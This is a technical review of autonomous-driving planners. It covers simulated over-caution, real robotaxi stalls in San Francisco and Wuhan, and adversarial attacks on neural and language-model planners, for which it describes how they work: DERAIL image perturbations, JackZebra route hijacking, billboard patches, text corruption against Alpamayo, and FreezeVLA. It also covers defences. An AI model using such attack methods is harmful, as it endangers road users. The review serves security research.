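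Stronger evidence of excessive caution comes from *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), which tested Apollo, Autoware and two other open-source systems. A good planner should wait while other traffic is close and drive on when the gaps are large enough. Apollo did not always do this, even though no attacker had placed anything in the scenes. At a yield sign, for two of the tested approach speeds, it waited correctly when traffic was close but failed to make safe progress at any of the larger distances tested. At traffic lights, for three of the tested speeds, it either failed to proceed or proceeded unsafely.

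The traffic-light result suggests that adjusting a single level of caution would not solve the problem. If a planner is too cautious in some scenes and not cautious enough in others of the same kind, a smaller margin would reduce the stalls but increase the dangerous manoeuvres. The rule has to distinguish the scenes better.

Finding all such rules is slow even for researchers with the source code. *SafePlanner* (2026) tests Apollo's planner by combining 80 possible transitions between driving scenes with 32 types of behaviour by other road users. It produced more critical scenarios in the same time than two earlier methods, but its tests reached only 84% of the planner's functions and 63% of the possible outcomes of the planner's decisions.

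## Driverless cars brought to a halt on public roads

Cars in commercial service stall too, but their operators rarely publish enough to show whether a planner caused the stall. Most of the cases below involve Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet that runs driverless taxis, or *robotaxis*, in San Francisco and elsewhere.

| Case | Deliberate? | What stopped the cars | How long |
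|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car among traffic cones, 2022 or earlier | No sign of it | Unknown, planner suspected | Over 10 minutes |
| Cones on robotaxis, San Francisco, 2023 | Yes | Cone on the hood, mechanism disputed | Until someone intervened |
| Car near a grass fire, Redwood City, August 2025 | No sign of it | Unknown | About 30 minutes to move it |
| Power cut, San Francisco, December 2025 | No | Often a wait for remote confirmation | At least 2 minutes per stop, upper limit undisclosed |
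| Baidu outage, Wuhan, March 2026 | No sign of it | Probably a lost connection to the company's servers | Up to almost 2 hours |
| Holiday gridlock, San Francisco, July 2026 | No | Empty batteries | Hours |
| Two Waymo cars at a green light, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 50 minutes |
| Flooding, San Francisco, November 2026 | No | Flooded street, exact cause unknown | Unknown |

### Cones beside a car and cones on top of one

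The oldest case most resembles the flaws that PlanFuzz found. Wan and colleagues cite a video of a Waymo car that got stuck in the middle of a road near traffic cones that weren't blocking its way, so other drivers had to pass in the oncoming lane. The car called for remote help twice, which made the problem worse, and a road crew eventually had to come. Wan and colleagues suspect the planner because the car's display showed the surroundings correctly, but they caution that no official report gives the cause. The display doesn't rule out a map error or a wrong forecast, and the remote operators' advice may have prolonged the stop.

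In 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel deliberately stopped robotaxis in a campaign against the expansion of Waymo and its competitor Cruise (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). The group posted a video showing that a traffic cone on the hood disables the car. Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) attributes dozens of such incidents to the group over a few months. According to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, the cars stayed where they were until a technician came to reset them. LAist reported that the activists avoided bus routes and cars with passengers.

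According to LAist, the cone confuses the car's sensors. Waymo told The Drive, in *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*, that the campaign was vandalism and that the activists misunderstood how its cars work. The cone may block a sensor's view, or the software may correctly detect an object touching the car and keep the car stopped. In the second case the planner is working correctly, since a person would also want to remove the cone before driving off. The campaign denied people a service, but it isn't evidence of an over-cautious planner in PlanFuzz's sense, because PlanFuzz's rules exclude obstacles directly in front of the vehicle.

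### What happens after a stop

If a driverless car can't continue its trip, its software should bring it to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state that keeps the risk of a crash low. Companies generally design robotaxis to pull over to a safe place, according to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026). People disagree about whether stopping in a live traffic lane is good enough. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the industry standard SAE J3016 to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. If a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't, he says, it arguably belongs in the standard's level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the system must manage without one.

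A driverless car often requests help before it stops trying to proceed. At Waymo, "fleet response" agents respond to queries from the car's software, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains. The agents advise the car but do not steer it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In principle, the software can reject all their suggestions, and Smith thinks this possibility has received too little attention. If remote advice fails, somebody has to travel to the car and move it.

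### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The best record of what followed is Waymo's (2026) answer to California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that they may cross, and wait for an answer. This worked well for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

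Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's criteria, meaning that the car stood still for at least two minutes and could not proceed without outside help. Together the stops lasted at least 53 hours. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself; in the rest, staff or emergency workers retrieved the car by hand. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way.

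SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, makes a widespread error in stating that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo had only about half that many cars in the area, so the number almost certainly counts stops, which averaged nearly two per car.

At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA's account of a city hearing in March 2026. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. In one case the city waited almost an hour for Waymo to respond. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January a Waymo representative had told the regulator only of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles.

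Remote help can run out quickly. Suppose ten agents each need half a minute per request, so that together they can answer 20 a minute. At 10 requests a minute, a car rarely waits long, but at 30 the queue grows by 10 cars a minute and reaches 150 after a quarter of an hour. The last car in the queue will then wait another seven and a half minutes. These numbers are invented; at the hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. A waiting car sends no new requests, which slows the growth of the queue, but it can also block other cars, which may then need help.

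Smith noticed in images of the power cut that some robotaxis were blocking others. Agents may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately. He also suspects that sorting and assigning requests poorly can cause longer delays than the shortage of agents alone would. Retrieval crews also have to drive through the traffic jam that the cars helped to cause.

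Experts and Waymo place the fault mainly in this support system. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Police1 that the stops looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the cars' own rules made them wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes the confirmation checks as a precaution from the company's early deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could usually manage the manoeuvre. Waymo's remedy also changes the cars' behaviour, since they now ask for confirmation less often in regions that staff have marked as blacked out.

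This case resembles semantic denial of service more than any other with a known cause, because the software was running and some cars waited at intersections they could have crossed. Asking for confirmation at a dark signal is sensible, but the cars had no good alternative when nobody answered in time.

### A hundred cars in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Reuters (2026) reports that police cited a "system failure" and a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected. Some stood in the fast lane of an expressway with traffic passing on both sides, according to Tech Brew. Other drivers rear-ended several of the robotaxis, though nobody reported injuries.

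*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The car stopped on an elevated ring road, and customer service did not answer. After half an hour, the passenger heard a recorded message citing a "network issue". The passenger could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's servers was a more likely cause than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article published 100 days after the cars stopped, states as fact that a lost connection triggered their minimal-risk strategy, which was to stop where they were. The article cites no official finding, so this cause is probable but not established.

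If this explanation is right, the outage combined a communication fault with a poor fallback. A car that has lost its connection can still detect the lanes and other traffic, so it should be able to pull over. These reports do not connect the outage to the flaws that PlanFuzz found in Baidu's Apollo software.

After the Baidu outage, China suspended new licences for level 4 vehicles, which also affected Baidu's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that authorisations resumed in July. Earlier that month, most of the Wuhan cars were still under covers in remote car parks.

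### Batteries, water and unexplained stops

A car can also block a road for reasons that have little to do with perception or planning. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars drained their batteries while idling in San Francisco gridlock over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, and then blocked traffic for hours. Better fleet management might have sent them to charge in time.

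Several Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco in November 2026 after heavy rain, with water up to three feet deep in places, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026), which relays a local blog. The report doesn't establish whether the cars stopped for deep water, which would be the right decision, or for a shallow puddle, which would be an error of perception or planning.

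Two other stops have no published explanation. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* includes a driver's account of waiting behind two Waymo cars for 50 minutes at a traffic light before calling the police. Near Redwood City, a driverless car stopped near an active grass fire and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer needed about half an hour to get into the car and move it. Senator Dave Cortese's office cites this stop as an argument for new legislation in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

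### Rules for stopped cars

California has responded with two sets of rules. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the first in 2026. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and police can cite a company for its cars' moving violations, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave and avoid it, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The regulations also update what companies have to report about system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

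The second is a state law, SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Conklin's *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026) points out that companies previously did not have to send anyone to a car causing an obstruction. The bill that reached the governor guarantees emergency services a contact at the scene and requires companies to tell local authorities where their cars are during a system-wide failure. If a car blocks emergency work for more than 30 minutes, the company faces a fine of up to $10,000. The stricter duties on operator support start in 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

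These rules mainly shorten the time until someone deals with a stopped car. A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard also covers the car's own behaviour. According to 凤凰网, the draft, completed in June 2026, requires the car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. A car that met this requirement would have had to respond sensibly both in Wuhan and at San Francisco's dark signals.

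### No documented attack on a planner in service

None of these cases is a known adversarial attack on prediction or planning, and nobody appears to have documented such an attack against a commercial vehicle on a public road. Only the cone campaign was clearly deliberate, and the people involved stopped the cars by placing cones on them.

The lack of documented attacks is weak evidence that none has happened. A box left beside a narrow lane looks like rubbish, and the company that holds the driving data has little reason to publish an embarrassing cause. Waymo first claimed that its figures on the power cut were confidential, then released them voluntarily. It also argues that nobody can always tell whether a car needed help unless an expert reviews each stop by hand. An attack that caused a few extra stops could easily go unnoticed among the routine ones.

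Experience with driverless cars on public roads suggests that "permanent stop" overstates the usual effect of an attack. In Wan and colleagues' simulations, no remote agent could tell the vehicle to drive on. A Waymo car would request advice from a remote agent, and on an ordinary day it would probably be moving again within minutes. However, the car among the cones shows that advice can fail, and remote help is scarcest when many cars stop at once. If many cars ran the same flawed planner, boxes at a few busy places could stop one after another, and each stop would add to the queue for remote help.

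Wan and colleagues expected attackers to act for political reasons or to harm a competitor, and the cone campaign was political. Activists willing to walk up to a car can stop it without exploiting a flaw in its planner, so roadside objects would mainly appeal to someone who wants to stay out of sight or to stop many cars without being there.

These cases offer less support for the argument about attacks that fake a lane change to make a car brake hard, because they involve cars that stood still for minutes or hours. The collisions in Wuhan do confirm one step of that argument, since they show that human drivers can fail to avoid a car that has stopped where they don't expect it.

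## Attacks on planners that are neural networks

PlanFuzz could trace Apollo's unnecessary stops to rules in the source code, such as the 40 cm buffer around static objects. The decisions of a neural network planner depend on millions of numbers learned from recorded driving, so it has no such rules to inspect. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which small changes to its input will alter those decisions.

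In a modular system, a manipulated camera image affects the planner only through the list of detected objects. The attacker has to add, remove or shift an object in this list, and the tracker then smooths out part of the error. In an end-to-end planner, an image encoder turns the camera images into *features*, a grid of numbers that describes the surroundings as if seen from above. The parts of the network that detect road users, forecast their movements and choose a path all use these features, and developers train the parts together. A small change to the image can therefore alter the path without causing an error in the list of objects, so checking that list might not reveal the attack.

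The simplest of these networks output a steering angle and an acceleration for every image. Many newer planners choose from a set of candidate paths instead. DiffusionDrive starts with 20 typical paths and adjusts them to the scene, while planners in the GTRS family use between 4,096 and 16,384. The network's scoring head rates each candidate based on the features, and the planner outputs the highest-scoring one.

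A planner that chooses the path with the highest score can switch to a different path after small changes in the scores. Suppose a path that stays behind a lorry scores 4.1 and a path that runs into it scores 3.8. An attack that lowers the first score by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2 makes the planner choose the second path. If an attack can change each score by at most d, it can change the choice only if 2d is larger than the gap between the two scores.

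### Making a dangerous path score highest

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) exploit this design with a white-box attack called DERAIL. The digital version changes the front camera's image by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels in each colour, about 3% of the range, which a person would hardly notice.

The attacker improves the alteration over 20 rounds of projected gradient descent, the method that Zhang and colleagues used on driven paths. The final choice of a path gets in the way of this method, because a slight change in the scores usually leaves the same candidate on top and gives no hint of which direction to take. During the search, DERAIL therefore replaces the chosen path with an average of all candidates, weighted by their scores. It then tries to increase the sum of three terms:

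- Forward aggression rewards distance covered straight ahead and penalises sideways movement, so the vehicle neither slows down for other road users nor steers around them.
- Boundary push rewards sideways movement, and in particular the largest deviation, which takes the vehicle off the road or into the wrong lane.
- Sudden braking rewards slow progress and abrupt changes of speed.

These terms partly counteract each other. When Bouzidi and colleagues removed the braking term, the collision rate rose for three of the four planners they tested. Removing the forward aggression term lowered the rate for all four, for example from 63% to 41% for DiffusionDrive on a subset of the scenes.

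The main test used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. NAVSIM takes one plan per scene, simulates the vehicle following it and gives a score between 0 and 1. A collision that is the vehicle's fault, or leaving the drivable area, reduces the score to zero. Otherwise it depends on progress, comfort, driving direction and the distance in time to a possible collision. The test is open-loop. The table compares DERAIL with whichever of three generic attacks caused the most collisions:

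| Planner | Candidate paths | Score, no attack | Score, DERAIL | Collisions, no attack | Collisions, generic attack | Collisions, DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.0% | 21.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 11.3% | 29.8% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 9.5% | 30.8% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 7.9% | 8.0% | 25.8% |

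DERAIL lowered the scores by 39.8% to 80.1%. (The paper's conclusion mentions collision rates of up to 60.4%, but in the results this is the share of scenes in which GTRS-DP left the road.)

The generic attacks had the same limit on image changes but different objectives. One increases the error that training minimises. Another pushes the image features as far as possible from their normal values, but this had practically no effect on DiffusionDrive's score. The third, DP-Attacker, comes from research on robot arms and disrupts the step-by-step refinement of a path. None of them is designed to produce a dangerous path, so much of the damage they do to the features either doesn't change the chosen path or changes it to another safe one. DERAIL's terms closely match what NAVSIM penalises, which helps it in this comparison, but a real attacker would also aim for a crash rather than a generally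 worse output.

Bouzidi and colleagues also report a 100% success rate for DERAIL on every planner, but this figure is nearly meaningless because they count any drop in the score as a success. In one of their tests on a single drive, a random pattern also achieved 100% by this measure on two of the four planners.

The paper's explanation of the weakness is only partly convincing. It argues that a large enough change in the features is sufficient to flip the choice, but its formula gives only an upper limit on how far the scores can move, so it can rule out a flip but can't show that one will happen. The paper also argues that a larger set of candidates contains more dangerous paths with scores close to the best one. Yet among the GTRS planners, GTRS-Dense, which has the most candidates, held up best, and GTRS-DP, which has the fewest, did worst. The planners differ in other ways, so the number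 of candidates may matter less than how the planner scores them.

GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense have additional scoring heads that predict whether each candidate path would cause a collision or leave the road. These heads may explain why the generic attacks barely affected GTRS-Dense's collision rate. But they use the same features as the rest of the network, so an attack that targets dangerous paths can make their predictions wrong too. None of the four planners checks the selected path against measured distances or the vehicle's limits before passing it on.

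### From altered images to patterns on the road

To use the digital attack, an attacker must alter the camera feed inside the vehicle. Computing the alteration takes one to two seconds per image, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 m, so the alteration would be ready too late for the scene it was meant for. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore also computed a single alteration in advance and applied it to every frame, which still lowered the scores by 28% to 76%, depending on the planner. With this method, the attacker doesn't need to compute alterations during the drive but still needs access to the feed.

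The physical version of DERAIL is a printed pattern, or *patch*, on another vehicle. Bouzidi and colleagues simulated this instead of printing the patch, by pasting it into recorded images over the middle of the nearest suitable vehicle 5 to 10 m away, at half the vehicle's apparent width and height. Averaged over all the drives tested, the collision rate rose from 1.3% to 13.6% for DiffusionDrive, from 2.6% to 9.1% for GTRS-Aug, from 0.7% to 2.9% for GTRS-Dense, and only from 9.3% to 10.7% for GTRS-DP.

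Even these lower figures probably overstate what a printed patch could do. Bouzidi and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each recorded drive and tested it on scenes from the same drive, whereas a real attacker would have to prepare the patch without knowing the scene. Digitally pasted patches also avoid most effects of glare, dirt and printing errors.

Digital alterations computed for one GTRS planner had some effect on other GTRS planners, which share an image encoder, but almost none carried over between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners. The two designs use different image resolutions and encoders. This poor transfer is a considerable obstacle to attacking a commercial vehicle, whose network is secret, although a manufacturer that builds on a published encoder loses some of that protection.

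### Wrong steering and a hijacked route

Networks that output steering and acceleration directly have no scoring head to attack, but small image changes can mislead them too. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026; method first published in a journal in 2024) computes one image alteration that disturbs both steering and speed throughout a recorded drive. Each round of the search runs the network on every image of the drive, adds up the errors in steering and acceleration, and adjusts the alteration to increase the total. It also reweights the two errors so that they grow at a similar rate, because otherwise the search might increase one but not the other.

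In tests on 14 urban drives, this white-box, digital attack caused average steering errors of 29.2° for a network called CILRS and 25.6° for CILR, but only 3.5° for MotionTransformer. It also caused average speed errors of 11 to 22 km/h. DeepManeuver, the best earlier attack on steering alone, caused average steering errors of 22.6° for CILRS and 17.0° for CILR, but hardly affected MotionTransformer (0.6°).

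A steering error of 29° would quickly take a car out of its lane, but Zhang, Keung and colleagues measured the errors on recordings, where the network's steering doesn't affect the next image. In a closed loop, the network might steer back, or the error might build up from one step to the next, as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles.

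Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, tested such an effect in a closed loop with an attack called JackZebra. A car with a screen on its back drives ahead of the victim and shows patterns that bias the victim's steering, adjusting them as the victim responds. The aim is to lead the victim to a destination the attacker chooses while the victim appears to drive normally. In CARLA, this worked on 34 of 39 routes for each of two planners, SimLingo, which includes a language model, and TCP, which does not. The success rate fell as the number of intersections increased, because the victim kept trying to return to its own route. Heavy rain and reflections from a low sun could also defeat the attack.

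These simulations have no control run in which the same car leads the way with a blank screen, so some of the victim's behaviour may come from an ordinary tendency to follow the car ahead. The physical test gives clearer evidence that the pattern affects the victim, because the steering changed with the pattern. On average, a victim set to drive straight ahead steered 20.5° to the left with patterns for left turns and 10° to 13° to the right with patterns for right turns. However, the victim was a small model car indoors, and the screen was a phone on another model car. Sun and colleagues did not test a full-size vehicle, whose planner might also use lidar or a detailed map.

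The attacker also needs the victim's network or a similar one. Patterns computed for one version of TCP mostly worked on two others, but this test covered only four routes and closely related networks. The result is weak evidence that JackZebra would work on an unfamiliar planner, given how poorly DERAIL transferred between families.

### Hostile drivers without deception

A dangerous driver can make an end-to-end planner fail without any tampering with its camera images. In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) tested two well-known planners, UniAD and VAD, on 500 traffic scenes recorded on real roads. Each test had two runs. In the first, the surrounding cars repeated their recorded movements while the planner drove the ego vehicle. In the second, one of those cars took a new, hostile path based on where the ego vehicle had gone in the first run.

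A prediction model suggests 32 paths for the hostile car, each with a probability. The test picks the one with the highest value of

p × cʷ × e^(−vJ),

where p is the path's probability, c is larger the earlier the path would lead to a collision, J measures how jerky the movement is, and w and v are fixed weights. The hostile car therefore looks for an early crash but avoids paths that a human driver would be unlikely to take. It cuts in, brakes suddenly in front of the ego vehicle or drives into its way at an intersection. The ego vehicle replans twice a second, so this is a closed-loop test.

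| Measure | UniAD, normal traffic | UniAD, hostile car | VAD, normal traffic | VAD, hostile car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 0.683 | 0.356 | 0.615 | 0.340 |
| Scenes completed | 86.7% | 39.8% | 80.6% | 40.8% |
| Share of route completed | 90.5% | 67.9% | 84.8% | 64.8% |
| Collision avoidance | 0.892 | 0.550 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| Staying on the road | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.929 | 0.941 |

The driving score combines the NAVSIM measures with the share of the route completed. Collisions cause nearly all of the drop in this score, since both planners stayed on the road about as well as before.

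The hostile cars drive dangerously rather than deceive the planner. Geng and colleagues' method favours paths that lead to a collision, whether or not the planner forecasts them correctly. In one example, UniAD apparently detected the danger, because its plan begins to swerve away from the hostile car, but the vehicle still crashes. The results show how badly these planners handle aggressive traffic, a weakness that developers could also address by training on such scenes. It remains unclear how many of the crashes a careful human driver would have avoided. The method ranks earlier collisions higher, which favours situations with little time to react, and Geng and colleagues did not test a rule-based planner on the same scenes.

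The generated camera images may also have contributed to the crashes. A recording can't show a car on a path it didn't take, so a generative model produced the images for this test. In a separate check, UniAD's average precision in detecting objects was 18.5% on generated images, against 37.9% on real ones. Geng and colleagues attribute the crashes to the hostile cars rather than the images, because the images look almost real and show the hostile cars in the right positions. The planners also handled such images well enough in normal traffic, but a planner that detects cars late may avoid crashing in steady traffic and still crash when a car cuts in.

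### Planners that use language

Some recent planners include a language model. They take camera images and often a written instruction, and many also produce a description of the scene or a reason for their decision. An attacker can therefore influence the vehicle through text as well as images.

In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) placed simulated patches on advertising surfaces in CARLA. A patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the planner accelerate towards a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and one on a motorway billboard was meant to make it turn right into a concrete barrier. The black-box attack tries many slightly different patches and moves towards those that bring the planner's written answer closer in meaning to a target sentence, such as one saying that the road is clear. Each patch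 took about 6,000 queries.

The three planners tested, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames with a patch, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without one. The error lasted six to eight consecutive frames on average, or three to four seconds at the sampling rate of two frames per second, which is long enough to matter even if the planner keeps updating its recommendation. These percentages measure recommendations, not collisions. The patches existed only in the simulator, where the search varied brightness by 10% and position by 5 pixels. Daylight, viewing angle and print quality vary far more on a real road.

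In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted the text input and left the images unchanged. They tested two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, a planner that writes a short piece of reasoning and outputs a path. The attacker may change capital letters, scramble words or add wrong characters, but may not insert new instructions. Faulty speech recognition in a car could cause some of the same errors by accident. The attack is digital because it acts on the text that reaches the model, not on a microphone.

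In the open-loop test, the attacker could try several corruptions and keep the most effective one. The attack changed the meaning of the first version's reasoning in 76% to 89% of cases, depending on which part of the reasoning the attacker targeted. In the closed-loop test, each step used one random corruption without a search. The vehicle deviated noticeably further from its reference path in 72% of runs with the first version and 48% with the second. Collisions, departures from the road and driving in the wrong lane also became more frequent.

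Those rates may include some chance deviations, because the simulator is partly random and even two runs with clean text can differ. Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtract the error of a clean run, but they count a run as a success if the remaining error exceeds a threshold over any sufficiently long stretch, which can also happen by chance.

The written reasoning often changed while the path stayed the same, and some large changes in the path came with almost no change in the reasoning. A safety monitor that relied on the reasoning could therefore miss dangerous plans and raise alarms about harmless ones.

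### Can an image freeze a neural planner?

The strongest evidence that an attack can stop this kind of network comes from robot arms. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three models that turn images and instructions into movements. Each model can output a marker that either ends the sequence of movements or commands the arm to do nothing. The attack changes the camera image by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels to make the model output this marker whatever the user asks.

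Because the attacker doesn't know the instruction in advance, Wang, Li and colleagues alternate between two searches. One replaces words in sample instructions with synonyms to find wordings that keep the robot arm moving, and the other adjusts the image until it freezes the arm despite these wordings. On simulated tasks, the attack succeeded in 95.4% of cases for OpenVLA, 73.3% for SpatialVLA and 59.8% for π0, an average of 76.2%. Random noise of the same strength froze OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases and never froze the other two. The attack is white-box and digital, and it wasn't tested on a physical robot.

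One of its advantages would carry over to driving. When an arm stops moving, its camera stays still, so the altered image remains effective. A stationary car's view is also nearly constant, apart from the traffic around it, while a car that swerves soon has a different view from the one the attacker prepared the image for.

The 76.2% figure itself doesn't apply to automated driving, because many driving networks output a fixed number of path points and have no marker for inaction. A missing output also has a different effect in a moving car, which at 50 km/h covers 14 m every second until something applies the brakes. Whether the car stops at all depends on the manufacturer's fallback. To keep the car stopped, an attacker would have to make the planner choose a path that brings the car to a standstill and then keep choosing it.

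It seems possible to keep a vehicle stopped on a clear road by attacking a planner with a scoring head. Such a planner needs candidate trajectories for standing still because it has to wait at red lights, and an attack like DERAIL could try to raise their scores. DERAIL has a term that rewards braking, but that term also rewards abrupt changes of speed, and Bouzidi and colleagues did not measure whether a vehicle would remain stopped. The attacks on language-based planners do not provide better evidence. Fernandez and colleagues tried to make the vehicle accelerate or turn. Teymoorianfard and colleagues report that corrupted text could prevent Alpamayo from producing any reasoning, but this would not necessarily stop the car.

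Corrupted text could also make the reasoning longer, which might delay the plan. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such delays from attacks that freeze a robot's actions. According to this survey, a delay causes a failure only under certain conditions, such as when there is too little spare time before the next command is due or when the fallback handles late results badly. If a planner normally needs 60 ms and has 100 ms available, an attack that raises the computing time to 90 ms has no effect on the vehicle, but one that raises it to 120 ms makes every plan late.

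## Defences and what they cost

Almost none of the cars an automated vehicle meets are attacking it, so a defence that makes ordinary forecasts slightly worse can do more harm than the attacks it prevents. A useful test therefore measures errors both with and without an attack. It also matters whether the attacker is *adaptive*, meaning that they know about the defence and compute the attack with it in place. A defence that works only against unaware attackers loses its value once someone examines a vehicle and finds out how the defence works.

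### Smoothing paths and training on noisy ones

Zhang and colleagues based their defences on the frequent changes of acceleration in their adversarial paths. They tested two defences on Apolloscape. Smoothing replaces each observed position with an average of the positions around it, which flattens small swerves. Data augmentation adds random shifts to some of the training paths, within the same limits as the attack, so that the model learns to give small irregularities less weight. The attacker in these tests knew every detail of the defence and adapted to it.

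Smoothing also flattens real manoeuvres. Suppose a car begins a lane change and its last three sideways positions are 0, 0.5 and 1.0 m. Their average is 0.5 m, so the model receives a position half a metre behind the true one. A model trained on smoothed paths can learn to allow for this lag, but an existing model can't. The average changes in prediction error were as follows:

| Defence | Error under attack | Error in normal traffic |
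|---|---|---|
| Augmentation and smoothing, with retraining | −26% | +11% |
| Smoothing every path, without retraining | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing only suspicious paths, without retraining | −12% | +6% |

The benefit depended on the model. Augmentation cut Trajectron++'s error under attack by 24%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting in a complicated network. Smoothing worked well for FQA.

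In the faked lane change described earlier, retraining reduced the average leftward error from 1.27 m to 0.91 m. The predicted path still crossed the ego vehicle's path, but yielding now required braking at 6 m/s² instead of 12 m/s². Ordinary tyres can manage that, but it is still emergency braking and slows the vehicle by 22 km/h each second.

### What to do with an alarm

Zhang and colleagues detect suspicious paths by calculating the variance of a car's acceleration over time and raising an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. This rule worked better than a classifier trained on the size and direction of the acceleration. It caught 88% of adversarial paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones.

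Suppose one path in 10,000 is adversarial, which is probably far more than in real traffic. A million paths then include 100 adversarial ones, of which the detector catches 88. It also raises about 270,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 3,070 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about one normal path in 11,000 while still catching 88% of the attacks.

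A planner can't brake for alarms like these, because with ten cars nearby, two or three would be active at almost any time. An attacker could also set off the alarm just by driving jerkily, without trying to fool the predictor. The response therefore has to be mild enough to do little harm when the alarm is false. Zhang and colleagues smooth the flagged path before making the forecast. A planner could also compare the forecasts from the smoothed and original paths. If only one shows the car cutting in, the planner could ease off the accelerator until later forecasts agree. Slowing at 1 m/s² for a second reduces speed by less than 4 km/h.

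An adaptive attacker may be able to avoid the alarm by adding the detector's threshold to the search's existing limits on speed and acceleration. Yin and colleagues' attack at nearly constant speed might go undetected even without this change.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training generates attacks while the model is learning and teaches it to forecast correctly despite them. If w stands for the numbers that define the network, H for the observed path, Δ for the attacker's shift, F for the true future and L for the forecast error, the aim is to find

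min over w of [ max over Δ of L(w, H + Δ, F) ],

with every shift in Δ below a fixed limit. Zhang and colleagues had decided against this method because it makes training expensive and may not protect against attacks with a different goal.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, found that the simplest form of adversarial training makes a predictor much less accurate in normal traffic. One reason is that a model trained on very noisy paths can learn to ignore them. The researchers illustrated this with a network that completes a handwritten digit from one quarter of the image. After training with adversarial noise, the network drew the same digit whichever quarter it received.

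Their method, RobustTraj, makes three changes:

- It switches off the model's random element when computing the training attacks, because randomness hides the direction in which the error grows.
- It also trains on unaltered paths, and penalises the network if an attack changes its internal representation of a path too much.
- It adds extra training paths that a real car could drive.

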